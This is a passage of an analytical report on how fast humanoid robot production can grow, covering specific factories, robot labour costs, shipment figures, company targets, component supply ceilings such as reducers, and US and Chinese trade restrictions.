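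Each robot has more than 50 types of screw, and the plant has an automated system that supplies each screw, sets the matching torque, controls the tightening and stores a record. This should prevent workers from using the wrong screw or forgetting one, but it is unclear whether a robot arm or a person holds the screwdriver. People probably connect the cables, since none of these accounts describes a machine doing it.

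At the end of the line, each robot is tested for more than four hours and then passes through a lighted tunnel that reveals surface flaws, Global Times reports. If the plant finished a robot every ten minutes, as UBTECH intends, at least 24 would be in testing at any time. Driverless carts and forklifts link the assembly, test and storage areas.

Liuzhou therefore belongs on the first of the four levels, where robots help. UBTECH could probably replace the humanoids there with more carts, conveyors and people and keep producing, but it needs the people in final assembly. It also gets its parts from outside, and its vice-president Pang Jianxin told Global Times that mass-producing complex components would be extremely difficult without China's suppliers.

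Nearly all of these details come from UBTECH, which has not published the hours its workers spend on each robot.

### The Foshan line

The humanoid maker Leju and the machinery company Dongfang Precision run an assembly line in Foshan, Guangdong province. A People's Daily reporter who visited in July 2026 saw staff working closely with automated equipment on dozens of operations, including mounting structural parts, connecting wires and adjusting sensors. Some accounts say the line needs no human assemblers, but no first-hand source confirms this.

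Workers also fetched parts from a cabinet that opened when they identified themselves, and the system weighed and counted what they took. Driverless carts then carried the parts to the workstations. At the end of the line, staff shoved each robot hard to check that it stayed on its feet. A photograph in People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) shows staff testing robots in the workshop.

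The line is nonetheless highly automated by one measure. People's Daily Online's *Automated humanoids production line in place* reports that machines do 92 per cent of the "key processes", using cameras for guidance and force control to fit parts. They assemble the most precise transmission parts to within 0.02 millimetres. Leju's founder, Leng Xiaokun, told 孙 and 扶 (2026) in *100多公里，珠三角极致压缩“研发—中试—量产”距离* that the company had "digitised" all 24 precision assembly steps, as Macao News' *Foshan launches China’s first automated humanoid robot line* also reports. "Digitised" is a weaker word than "automated", because a person may still do the work while a computer gives the instructions and records the result.

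The 92 per cent may be 22 steps out of 24. It is a share of steps, not of working hours, and the remaining steps could take the longest. Southern Metropolis Daily (2026), in *从传统装备制造到具身智能*, reports that the line's production efficiency is 50 per cent higher than that of manual assembly. If efficiency means output per worker, each robot now takes two thirds of the labour it took before. If automation had removed 92 per cent of the labour, output per worker would have risen more than twelvefold.

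Leng also says that each robot goes through 77 checks and 41 automated tests. If the 41 are among the 77, people are involved in the other 36. He adds that Chinese suppliers provide over 95 per cent of the robot's core components, with advanced chips the main gap. That percentage measures closure for a country, not how much of the suppliers' work robots do.

### Fanuc, Figure, Apptronik and 1X

Fanuc, a Japanese company, has used robot arms to make robot arms for over 40 years. In the early 1980s, its plant near Mount Fuji machined parts through the night with almost nobody on the floor, and people assembled the robots by day. Fanuc later automated much of the assembly. According to a 2003 press account, which others have repeated since, its robots built about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days.

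Even if that was accurate, people still supplied materials, maintained the machines and designed the products. But Fanuc comes closer to the second level, robotic final assembly, than any humanoid maker does. Its product is much easier to assemble than a humanoid, because a typical industrial arm has six large joints and no fingers, and Fanuc has had decades to refine its designs to suit its own machines.

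Fanuc's experience also suggests that robotic assembly alone may not be enough for runaway growth. Its arms helped to make more arms for decades without that happening. Fanuc had no reason to make more arms than its customers would buy, and demand was limited because the arms could do only programmed, repetitive work. The company also depended on outside suppliers for many of its inputs.

*Figure AI unveils BotQ high-volume humanoid manufacturing facility* (The Robot Report, March 2025) describes two machines that automate steps at BotQ, Figure's factory in California. One greases gearboxes, placing the grease more accurately than a worker with a grease gun. The other picks up, scans and tests battery cells before loading them into a pack, and is much faster than a person.

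Figure saved more time by changing the parts. It had cut many parts of its earlier robot from solid metal, and some took over a week to machine. Moulds and stamping tools can make their replacements in under 20 seconds. Figure also merged parts so that workers or robots had fewer to join.

At that point, Figure expected humanoids to start carrying materials and assembling some key components later in 2025, with people overseeing them. The announcement is good evidence for the greasing and battery machines, which Figure had already installed, but weak evidence for work its humanoids had yet to start.

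The Texas company Apptronik made a similar announcement in February 2025 with Jabil, a contract manufacturer. Jabil would build Apptronik's Apollo humanoids and test them in its own plants on jobs such as sorting, inspection, bringing parts to the line and some sub-assembly. The companies raised the possibility that Apollo robots would build other Apollo robots, but a plan to test them doesn't show that they took over any assembly step.

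1X makes a household humanoid, NEO, in Hayward, California, and produces many of the parts itself, including motors. Its robots could therefore in principle work on more of the supply chain than robots at a company that only assembles humanoids, although making parts in-house doesn't mean that robots make them.

### What an hour of robot work costs

A manufacturer deciding between a person, a fixed machine and a humanoid can compare what each charges, in effect, for a useful hour, meaning as much work as a person does in an hour. For a robot the cost is roughly

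c = [(P/L + M)/h + w/k] / s.

P is the robot's price, L its life in years, M its yearly upkeep and h the hours it runs per year. The hourly wage is w, one person supervises k robots, and s is the robot's speed compared with a person's. The formula divides by s because a robot at a third of human speed has to run for three hours to do what a person does in one.

In this example, a humanoid costs $30,000 (the price Binder uses), lasts three years and needs $3,000 of upkeep a year. The factory schedules it for 20 hours a day on 300 days a year, and it works for 80 per cent of that time, or 4,800 hours a year. It works at a third of human speed, the fast end of Rivière and Denain's range. One person, paid $30 an hour, looks after four robots.

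Buying and maintaining the robot costs $13,000 a year, or $2.71 per running hour. Supervision adds $7.50, bringing the total to $10.21 per running hour. The cost per useful hour is three times that, about $31, so the robot saves no money.

| Option | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|
| Person | $30 |
| Humanoid as described | $31 |
| Same, but one person supervises 50 | $10 |
| Same as the first humanoid, but it wears out in one year | $43 |
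| Same as the first humanoid, but one person teleoperates it | $98 |
| Same as the first humanoid, but it costs $300,000, with $30,000 of upkeep a year | $104 |
| Fixed machine, in full use for ten years | $7 |
| Fixed machine, in use a quarter of the time and scrapped after two years | $75 |

The supervision ratio of 50 comes from *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop* (Edwards, 2026). Edwards thinks one person could oversee 50 robots if that person stepped in only for unusual problems. He also reports that one leading developer put the cost of a humanoid at several hundred thousand dollars. Cheaper Chinese models can do less, and United States regulators have moved to ban their import. Edwards is a founder of a company that sells parcel-handling robots, so humanoids could compete with its products.

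For a cheap robot, supervision can easily cost more than the machine. If supervisors earn the same wage w as the workers, supervision alone costs w/(ks) per useful hour, where k is the number of robots each supervisor looks after and s is the robots' speed relative to a human. The robots can save money only if ks is greater than 1. At a third of human speed, one person has to supervise more than three robots to save any money, even if the robots are free. For the same reason, teleoperation can't save money on ordinary factory work unless the operators are paid much less than the workers they replace.

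Binder's six-week payback estimate leaves out the cost of supervision and assumes the robot works at full human speed. With the slower robot and one supervisor for every 50 robots, payback takes about eight and a half months, which is still very good. Aitu estimates 18 months for its fabric-handling robots.

Humanoids are less likely to save money where wages are low. At $8 an hour, which is nearer to factory pay in China, the first humanoid in the table would cost $14 per useful hour, and with one supervisor for 50 robots it would still cost about $8.60. Many of the first humanoid factories are in China, where the robots have to be faster, cheaper or longer-lasting than in America to save money. Companies may still buy them because they can't find workers, or to collect training data.

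The formula also leaves out damage. Suppose a worker does a job once a minute, and the robot ruins a $200 actuator once in every 1,000 attempts. That adds $12 to the cost of each useful hour, which is more than the entire hourly cost of the well-supervised humanoid. So a robot can be economical for carrying boxes long before it is for fitting expensive parts.

The fixed machine in the table costs $500,000 with installation, works three times as fast as a person, and needs $50,000 of upkeep a year. In full use it runs 5,400 hours a year, and one person tends ten machines. It is the cheapest choice for making one part in large, steady volume. It becomes very expensive if the design soon changes or there isn't enough work to keep it busy, as is the case in much of a young humanoid industry. There is still a use, then, for a humanoid that can stay busy by moving among several such jobs.

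### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla badly misjudged how much to automate in 2017 and 2018. Musk wanted the Model 3 line to be far more automated than other car factories, and planned to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017. Tesla made only 2,425 in the entire last quarter of that year.

The problems were partly in making battery modules and partly in moving and fitting parts. Tesla had installed a complicated network of conveyors to bring parts to the line, but it worked so poorly that the company tore it out. A robot that was supposed to place a fluffy fibreglass mat on top of the battery pack kept failing to pick up the mat. Engineers then tested cars without the mat, found no noticeable difference in noise, and dropped it.

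In April 2018 Musk wrote that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla brought in more workers and built a simpler assembly line in a large tent beside the factory. Production reached 5,000 cars in the last week of June. Tesla was also making other fixes at the time, so the extra workers were not the only cause.

Automated lines are fragile because one stopped station can stop all the others. If a line has 20 stations, each working 98 per cent of the time, with no stock of parts between them, the whole line works only 67 per cent of the time. With 50 stations, it works 36 per cent of the time. People help keep a line running by straightening a bent clip, setting aside a bad part or helping at the next station. They can also tell an engineer that a part is hard to fit.

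Supporters of humanoids could argue that Tesla's machines failed because they were inflexible, and that a general-purpose robot could learn a different job when the design changed, without anyone having to tear out a conveyor. Manufacturers can also test a layout more cheaply now. For example, UBTECH and Siemens made a full digital copy of the Liuzhou workshop, with its workstations, shelves and carts, before production started.

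Both points are reasonable, but a simulation that models carts well may still model cables badly. Retraining also takes time, and a half-trained robot stops the line just as a broken conveyor does. Tesla's reported difficulties with Optimus hands in 2026 look similar to earlier problems, since people again had to finish what the equipment could not. It is safer for people to build the early versions, simplify the design using what they learn, and then automate the steps that have stopped changing. Because each humanoid model replaces the last within a year or two, this approach could delay automation for some time.

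### Does the worker need a human shape?

The best case for the human form is that factories already have benches, doors and tools sized for people. A gear supplier with 30 old machine tools could put a humanoid in front of each without rebuilding the shop. One design could also serve many industries, so its makers could spread development costs over a very large number of units. And a robot with human proportions can make better use of recordings of people at work.

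Forethought and Binder expect this advantage to fade as factories change to suit their machines. Binder compares robots to AI programming agents, which write code without typing on a keyboard. He imagines an automated economy with a workforce of arms on factory floors, self-driving cranes and excavators, and manipulators on all kinds of mobile bases.

Brooks, who doubts humanoids, reaches a similar conclusion. He expects future robots will often have wheels, varying numbers of arms and simpler hands, and that people will still call them humanoids. He also warns that a full-sized walking robot is dangerous to stand near, because it holds a lot of energy and can fall. A factory that has to keep people several metres away from its humanoids loses much of the benefit of putting them in spaces built for people.

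Manufacturers have so far bought more robots of other shapes than humanoids. Guangdong, one of the centres of the industry, had just over 2,000 humanoids working in manufacturing firms by mid-November 2026, according to *“十骏”集结、千机进厂* (Nanfang Daily, 2026). China produced 98,677 industrial robots in July, Global Times reports, or about 2,000 every 15 hours. Robot arms have had a 60-year head start, however, so the comparison is a better guide to the present than to which shape manufacturers will eventually prefer.

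Specialised machines are also faster. Edwards puts the best humanoid demonstrations of parcel sorting at around 1,000 picks an hour, compared with 1,300 to nearly 3,000 for robots built for the job. The difference matters most at high volume, and less at a small supplier that makes 40 different parts in a week and could not keep a specialised machine busy.

UBTECH makes a walking humanoid, the Walker S, but the Cruzr models that carry materials at its own plant in Liuzhou have wheels, according to Sözcü. UBTECH evidently saw little need for legs on a flat factory floor. It relied on robot arms and people for the assembly itself.

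Robot arms and fixed machines will probably take over most steps in new robot factories, where engineers can design the product and the building together. Humanoids have better prospects at the thousands of existing suppliers, and in repairs and other irregular jobs where someone has to go to the machine. Those jobs also need the most general skill, so the work where a human shape is most useful may be the last that robots can do well enough.

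## How fast output can grow while people build the robots

People still do most of the work of making humanoids, so companies increase output as they do for other products, by adding factories, workers and suppliers. A forecaster needs to know how fast output can grow this way before judging what robots could add.

### Robots built, shipped and at work

Makers seldom publish how many robots they build, so market researchers count shipments instead. For 2025, Omdia counted about 13,000, according to TechNode (2026), while IDC counted nearly 18,000, as Tarre (2026) reports in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a figure for installations that matches the 16,000 robots Denain and Rivière estimate manufacturers built.

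The gap between counts is similar for the first half of 2026. In August, TechNode (2026) reported about 19,100 shipments and Counterpoint Research (2026) reported over 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to 聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台* (2026). By all three counts, shipments were roughly four to five times those of a year earlier.

Counts for single companies are less reliable. Counterpoint credits the Chinese company Galbot with over 1,100 robots in that half-year, but IDC credits it with about 400, according to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış* (2026). The two firms may disagree about whether Galbot's wheeled robots are humanoids. IDC's ten largest makers, as Webtekno lists them, account for only about 17,300 robots. The list probably omits some larger makers, because otherwise the other 7,700 robots would have to come from companies that each shipped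 fewer than the few dozen credited to tenth-placed Figure.

Makers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in July to September 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to Counterpoint's latest figures, from 4 December. IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) both report these figures. If the last quarter only matches the third, makers will have shipped about 54,000 in 2026, 3.4 times Counterpoint's figure for 2025. Yearly output would then be doubling about every seven months. The stock would be growing at least as fast, since roughly three quarters of all humanoids ever shipped would be less than a year old.

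Makers don't sell every robot they ship, because some customers rent them and Tesla keeps its own for training. Orders exceed deliveries. Tarre reports an IDC estimate that customers had ordered over 35,000 humanoids in total by the end of 2025. Some demand comes from governments. Webtekno reports that Chinese customers bought 78 per cent of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026, partly for state-backed "robot schools" that gather training data.

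Far fewer robots do paid work. Counterpoint Research estimates that over 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, performance, data collection and research. Another 19 per cent were for service and guidance, including work in shops. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehousing and logistics 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots in total. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 per cent, which fits Counterpoint's figures only if "commercial" includes robots hired out to perform.

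Even 4,000 is probably too high for the number of robots doing useful work in factories and warehouses. Vedomosti reports that Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, says factory and warehouse projects are still mostly experimental. He expects clearer growth in them in the first half of 2027.

| What to count | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Robots built | About 16,000 in 2025, an estimate |
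| Robots shipped | Over 38,000 in January to September 2026 |
| Robots ordered | Over 35,000 in total by the end of 2025 |
| Robots shipped for factories and warehouses | About 4,000 in January to June 2026, mostly for trials |
| Robots whose work pays for their cost | No public count |

### Targets and results

Companies' targets have been well above their output. AgiBot, the largest maker, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Counterpoint's figures imply that it had shipped about 14,300 by the end of September. To reach 40,000, it would have to ship about 25,700 in the fourth quarter, more than all makers worldwide shipped in the third. The target may include robots that Counterpoint doesn't count as humanoids.

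| Company | Target or capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 40,000 to 50,000 shipments in 2026 | About 14,300 by the end of September |
| UBTECH | 5,000 Walker S robots in 2026 | About 4,100 robots of all models by the end of September |
| Figure | 12,000 a year from its first BotQ line | A few dozen in January to June 2026 |
| 1X | Up to 10,000 for companies owned by the investor EQT by 2030 | Not among IDC's ten largest makers in January to June 2026 |
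| Tesla | About 5,000 in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | A few hundred in 2025, and early production on its main line in October 2026 |

Unitree has done better than most humanoid makers. Counterpoint's figures imply that it shipped about 11,200 humanoids in nine months, at least double its total for all of 2025. Its main buyers are researchers, teachers and developers, who don't need the robots to do useful work.

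UBTECH raised its target for the Walker S, its industrial humanoid, from between 2,000 and 3,000 to 5,000. Its total shipments jumped in the third quarter, but IT Home attributes much of the rise to a new series of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions. The company's Liuzhou plant can make one industrial humanoid every ten minutes and 10,000 a year, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 208 eight-hour days, so the stated capacity seems to assume a single daily shift. Adding two more shifts could roughly triple it without a new building. UBTECH's output currently seems to be limited more by demand than by factory space.

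Tesla is the clearest example of a missed target. In March 2025 Musk told employees that the company hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year and about 50,000 in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Omdia found Tesla shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025. Robotics & Automation News (2026) cites a higher estimate from Counterpoint, that Tesla accounted for nearly 5 per cent of installations, or about 800 robots.

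Tesla then ended production of two car models to make room for Optimus at its plant in Fremont, California. In October 2026 it announced that production had begun there but did not say how many robots it had built, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Press reports in September had put output at hundreds a week. At 500 a week, Tesla would build about 7,500 between mid-September and the end of the year, far short of 50,000. The first robots from Fremont go to an internal programme that gathers training data.

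The new line is meant to make a million robots a year. Musk told investors that reaching this rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer", according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports a target of 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. To get there from 500 a week in September 2026, Tesla would have to double its weekly output about every three months. At Tesla's annual meeting in December, Musk said he expected the company to be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). Tesla is also building a line in Texas with a planned capacity of 10 million robots a year, according to iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* (2026).

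Tesla has raised output this fast before, when weekly Model 3 production doubled about every seven weeks between late 2017 and June 2018. A line that already has its equipment can speed up much faster than an industry that still has to build factories. But the Model 3's suppliers had been making car parts for decades and its design was ready for sale, while Tesla is still working on Optimus's durability.

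### What a surge in demand could do

A humanoid that could do most manual jobs would attract far more orders than factories could fill, so output would depend on how fast supply could respond. Denain and Rivière studied earlier cases of sudden jumps in demand for complex products. The table gives their yearly growth factors and the implied doubling time of yearly output after each jump.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
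|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

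In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, a jump in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. For humanoids, they suppose that growth first slows to a doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year, and that output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. A demand shock would then raise growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year, and three years later output would be roughly 9 to 34 million a year. Denain and Rivière give the range as 10 to 30 million.

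The starting figure of 200,000 still looks reasonable. Shipments of 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 amount to 64,000 a year. If that rate doubled every nine months from then, it would reach about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027.

Extending the six-month doubling would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. They put more weight on quadrupeds, four-legged robots that companies already buy for inspection and security. Manufacturers made about 81,000 of these in 2025, and yearly output was doubling every ten months. Growth may slow once a market matures. Output of robot arms, about 570,000 in 2025, doubles only every eight years.

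Wartime production is an imperfect guide to a boom in robots. A government at war can order a car maker to build tanks, but a robot buyer can't order a company to build robots. On the other hand, a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour might be worth far more than any product in the table, so investors would have more reason to pay for new factories and parts. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

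### How long factories take

A surge in demand can't raise output much until new factories open. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China if cost doesn't matter, although 10 to 12 is usual. In most Western countries, building a factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing plant is quicker there. Ford converted one in Kentucky to make electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

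Tesla's Fremont factory is a more recent example. The last cars left the line in early May 2026, according to Infobae, and robot production began in October, about five and a half months later. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that Tesla removed the old car lines in 46 days, but about 10,000 components and production details still needed work. If the line takes another year or more to reach full speed, the whole conversion will take at least a year and a half. A forecast based only on the time to the first robot will therefore overestimate output in the following year.

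Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, a plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics, to estimate how much factory space humanoid production would need. The plant covers 70,000 square feet and is meant to make 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60 per cent of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot that car plants make. At that rate, 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

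This estimate depends on a target that Agility has not come close to meeting. RoboFab makes 150 to 500 robots a year, and at that density 10 million would need 13 to 42 times as much space as estimated. Low orders may explain much of the gap, as they seem to at UBTECH. Car plants have a similar figure to 0.09, which makes it plausible, but nobody has yet run a humanoid factory at that density for a year.

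### The reducer ceiling

New factories also need parts. For each type of part, the world's yearly output divided by the number in each robot gives the most robots that manufacturers could build in a year. The lowest of these ceilings limits production. If S is the world's yearly output of a part and n is the number in each robot, the limit is

output ≤ the smallest S/n among all the parts.

Denain and Rivière find that high-precision reducers set the lowest ceiling, and they distinguish three types. Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, suit heavily loaded joints such as the thigh. Cycloidal reducers, which use a wobbling disc, are common in elbows. Strain-wave reducers have a thin gear that flexes, which makes them compact enough for wrists and fingers.

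| Reducer | World output a year | Number in each humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | About 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | About 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave | About 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

The ceiling is therefore about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output of 2025. Designers could get around a shortage of one type of reducer by using another, but even if the three types were fully interchangeable, 17 million reducers at 22 per robot would be enough for only about 770,000 humanoids.

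The actual ceiling is lower, because the calculation gives every reducer to humanoids, while robot arms and other machines need them too. If each of the 570,000 robot arms made in a year used two cycloidal reducers, only about 860,000 would be left, enough for 215,000 humanoids. Humanoid makers could outbid the arm makers, but that would leave fewer robot arms for their own factories.

Better hands would lower the ceiling further. Denain and Rivière's figures are for a fairly simple robot with limited dexterity in its hands. Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. If each of the 50 needed a strain-wave reducer, a robot would use 62 reducers instead of 12, and the world's output would be enough for about 194,000 robots. However, finger reducers are much smaller than those for other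 joints, so they may need separate production lines. Denain and Rivière expect early buyers in warehouses and light manufacturing to manage with simpler hands.

Suppliers can expand reducer production without clean rooms, and the parts need only micrometre tolerances, a thousand times looser than the nanometre tolerances of chip-making. Chinese suppliers are investing heavily and accept lower profits than the Japanese companies that have led the market. Denain and Rivière think it is reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

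Making 10 million humanoids a year would take 20 times today's reducer output. To get there in three years, suppliers would have to multiply their output by 2.7 each year, almost as fast as American fighter production grew in the Second World War. That is possible, but aircraft makers could count on the government to buy their planes.

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where the demand shock comes at the end of 2027. Building factories takes up much of 2028, which leaves about two years of rapid production. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck with reducers and would probably also require simple hands. These figures are lower than their estimate of 10 to 30 million based on wartime growth because the scenario allows for the time needed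 to build factories and expand the supply of parts.

### Screws, sensors and magnets

If reducer makers expanded quickly, other parts would soon limit production. Denain and Rivière estimate that the supply of torque sensors and the supply of precise encoders, which measure joint angles, would each limit production to 1.25 million humanoids a year. The limit for planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push and are used in some humanoids' legs, is 1.5 million. Public data on these parts is poor, so the true limits may be higher. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring would not limit production, because other industries already buy them in enormous quantities.

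McKinsey is more worried about roller screws than about most reducers, because few companies make the screws, delivery takes a long time, and there are few substitutes. McKinsey also considers production of strain-wave reducers harder to expand than that of cycloidal ones. Denain and Rivière give strain-wave reducers the higher ceiling, but they compare present output, so the two views are compatible. Strain-wave reducers might therefore become the main limit later, although their output is larger today.

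McKinsey also explains why suppliers hold back. They won't build large production lines until humanoid makers can promise several years of orders, but the makers can't promise that while robots are too expensive to sell in large numbers. The parts for a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000, and the usual long-term goal is under $20,000. Designs also change often, which makes a specialised production line a risky investment. Many companies therefore design and build their own actuators. This gives them control over their supply, but each has to solve the same manufacturing problems separately.

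Factories outside China could run short of magnets even when the world as a whole has plenty. Even at several kilograms per robot, a million humanoids would need only a few thousand tonnes of rare-earth magnets, while the world makes hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year. But China has about 69 per cent of rare-earth mining and 90 per cent of the capacity for refining and magnet-making, according to McKinsey, and it requires licences for some exports. Musk has said that limits on magnet supply affected Optimus.

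### Trade restrictions

The United States and China both restricted trade in robots in 2026. On 28 July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves most electronic devices before they can enter the American market, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of security risks. The category covers mobile robots, including humanoids and quadrupeds, and new models generally can't be approved. Sellers can still import models approved earlier, and the rule doesn't apply to purchases by the federal government (FCC fact sheet, 2026). The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) also exempts any device that the Department of War clears.

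The rule therefore applies to any robot made abroad, including one that an American company makes in Mexico. But the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that it is widely understood to target China. The rule's effect will grow as new models replace the approved ones.

China responded on 30 November by requiring export licences, from 29 December, for certain legged and wheeled robots that could have military uses and for some integrated joints and software, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge* reports that the thresholds include a speed of 20 kilometres an hour for legged robots and stable operation above 55 or below minus 30 degrees Celsius. Exemptions for certain one- and two-legged machines may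 mean that many humanoids avoid the hardware rules, but the software rules would still apply.

The controls seem unlikely to reduce Chinese output soon. Chinese companies made 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, and most of their customers are in China. Unitree is more exposed than UBTECH because it earns 40 per cent of its revenue abroad, according to Citi analysts cited by CNA.

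The limits on joints could do more harm to American companies. 24 Kanal's *Китай вводить нові експортні правила* (2026), which retells a report by Ars Technica, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the actuators for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from Chinese suppliers in 2025 and $58,000 from suppliers elsewhere. For a million robots, the difference would be $36 billion. An American company that lost its Chinese suppliers would also have to wait for new suppliers to build factories, which takes longest in the countries where the company would need those factories.

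China can expand robot production with its own parts, factories and customers, so restrictions may slow the rest of the world without much affecting global output. That would change if Chinese makers came to depend on foreign buyers, or if American limits on advanced chips slowed development of the software that would make Chinese robots worth buying.

### Forecasts and the demand they assume

Market forecasts have been too low so far. In July 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* predicted 38,000 shipments in 2030. By Counterpoint's count, makers passed that number in the first nine months of 2026. In April 2026, TrendForce expected Chinese output to rise by 94 per cent that year, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. Over the next few months, makers worldwide shipped more robots than that growth rate implied,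 and nearly all of them were Chinese.

Morgan Stanley's forecast was also too low. In June, Fortune reported that the bank expected China's humanoid sales to reach about 28,000 in 2026, but Chinese makers shipped about 37,000 robots in the first nine months. In 2024, Goldman Sachs forecast about 250,000 shipments worldwide in 2030, nearly all for industrial use. *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), published by IDC in April, forecast 510,000 for the same year, and IDC later raised this to over 750,000.

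| Source of the estimate | Humanoids a year | Demand it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast reported by TechNode | 500,000 by 2030 | Growth from mainly commercial and industrial buyers |
| IDC | Over 750,000 in 2030 | Spread into factories, shops, transport, leisure and homes |
| Omdia | Over 1 million by the early 2030s, and nearly 2.6 million by 2035 | Robots that become gradually more capable and cheaper |
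| Denain and Rivière, clearly achievable | 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030 | Almost unlimited, from the end of 2027 |
| Denain and Rivière, plausible | 5 to 10 million by the end of 2030 | The same, with rapid growth in reducer output |

Fortune and Gizmochina (2026) report Omdia's two figures. The market forecasts assume slower growth than in recent years. To go from 18,000 shipments in 2025 to 750,000 in 2030, yearly output has to double about every 11 months, compared with about every seven months in 2026. IDC's forecast would therefore be too low again if the present pace lasted. Unlike Denain and Rivière's figures, it doesn't depend on a robot that can do most manual jobs. Their figures are about supply, and are of little use for predicting output in 2030 if the demand shock comes in 2032 or never.

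Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that the world's car plants could make roughly a billion humanoid robots a year if they switched to making robots, because a humanoid weighs so much less than a car. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. If a car weighs 1.5 tonnes and a humanoid 70 kilograms, the same total weight would make 1.9 billion humanoids, so Todd's figure allows for robots being about twice as hard to make per kilogram.

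Based on floor space, the converted plants would make about 80 million robots a year, less than a tenth of Todd's estimate, because Denain and Rivière's densities are nearly the same for cars and humanoids. A humanoid is light, but workers have to fit and test its dozens of precise joints, which takes factory space and time. Better designs could narrow the gap, as they have for phones and laptops.

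Parts would be a problem on either estimate. At six planetary reducers each, 80 million humanoids would need 480 million reducers, 160 times current output, and a billion humanoids would need 2,000 times current output. Todd's estimate also assumes that people would give up nearly all new cars to get robots. They might convert a tenth of the car plants much sooner. Based on floor space, that would yield about 8 million robots a year, which is within the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030.

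## How much robots would speed up their own production

The growth paths so far assume that people do nearly all the work of making robots. Robots could help with that work long before they could replace the people doing it. Their effect on output would depend on how many hours of work each robot takes to build, and on whether a shortage of labour limits production.

### Hours in final assembly

Denain and Rivière estimate staffing from the size of the factories. It takes about 2,000 people to build one of Tesla's largest plants, so the 20 plants needed for 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 construction workers. Battery plants employ about as many people to run them as it took to build them, and car plants employ two to three times as many, so they estimate an operating staff of 40,000 to 120,000. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, that comes to 8 to 24 hours of work per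 robot.

Agility's plans imply a much higher figure. Agility Robotics' *Opening RoboFab* (2023) projected more than 500 workers and more than 10,000 robots a year at full capacity, or about 100 hours of labour per robot. If the plant reached 60 per cent of that output with the same staff, as Denain and Rivière's discount suggests, each robot would take about 167 hours. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, which may explain part of the gap. Neither estimate comes from a plant that has made humanoids on this scale.

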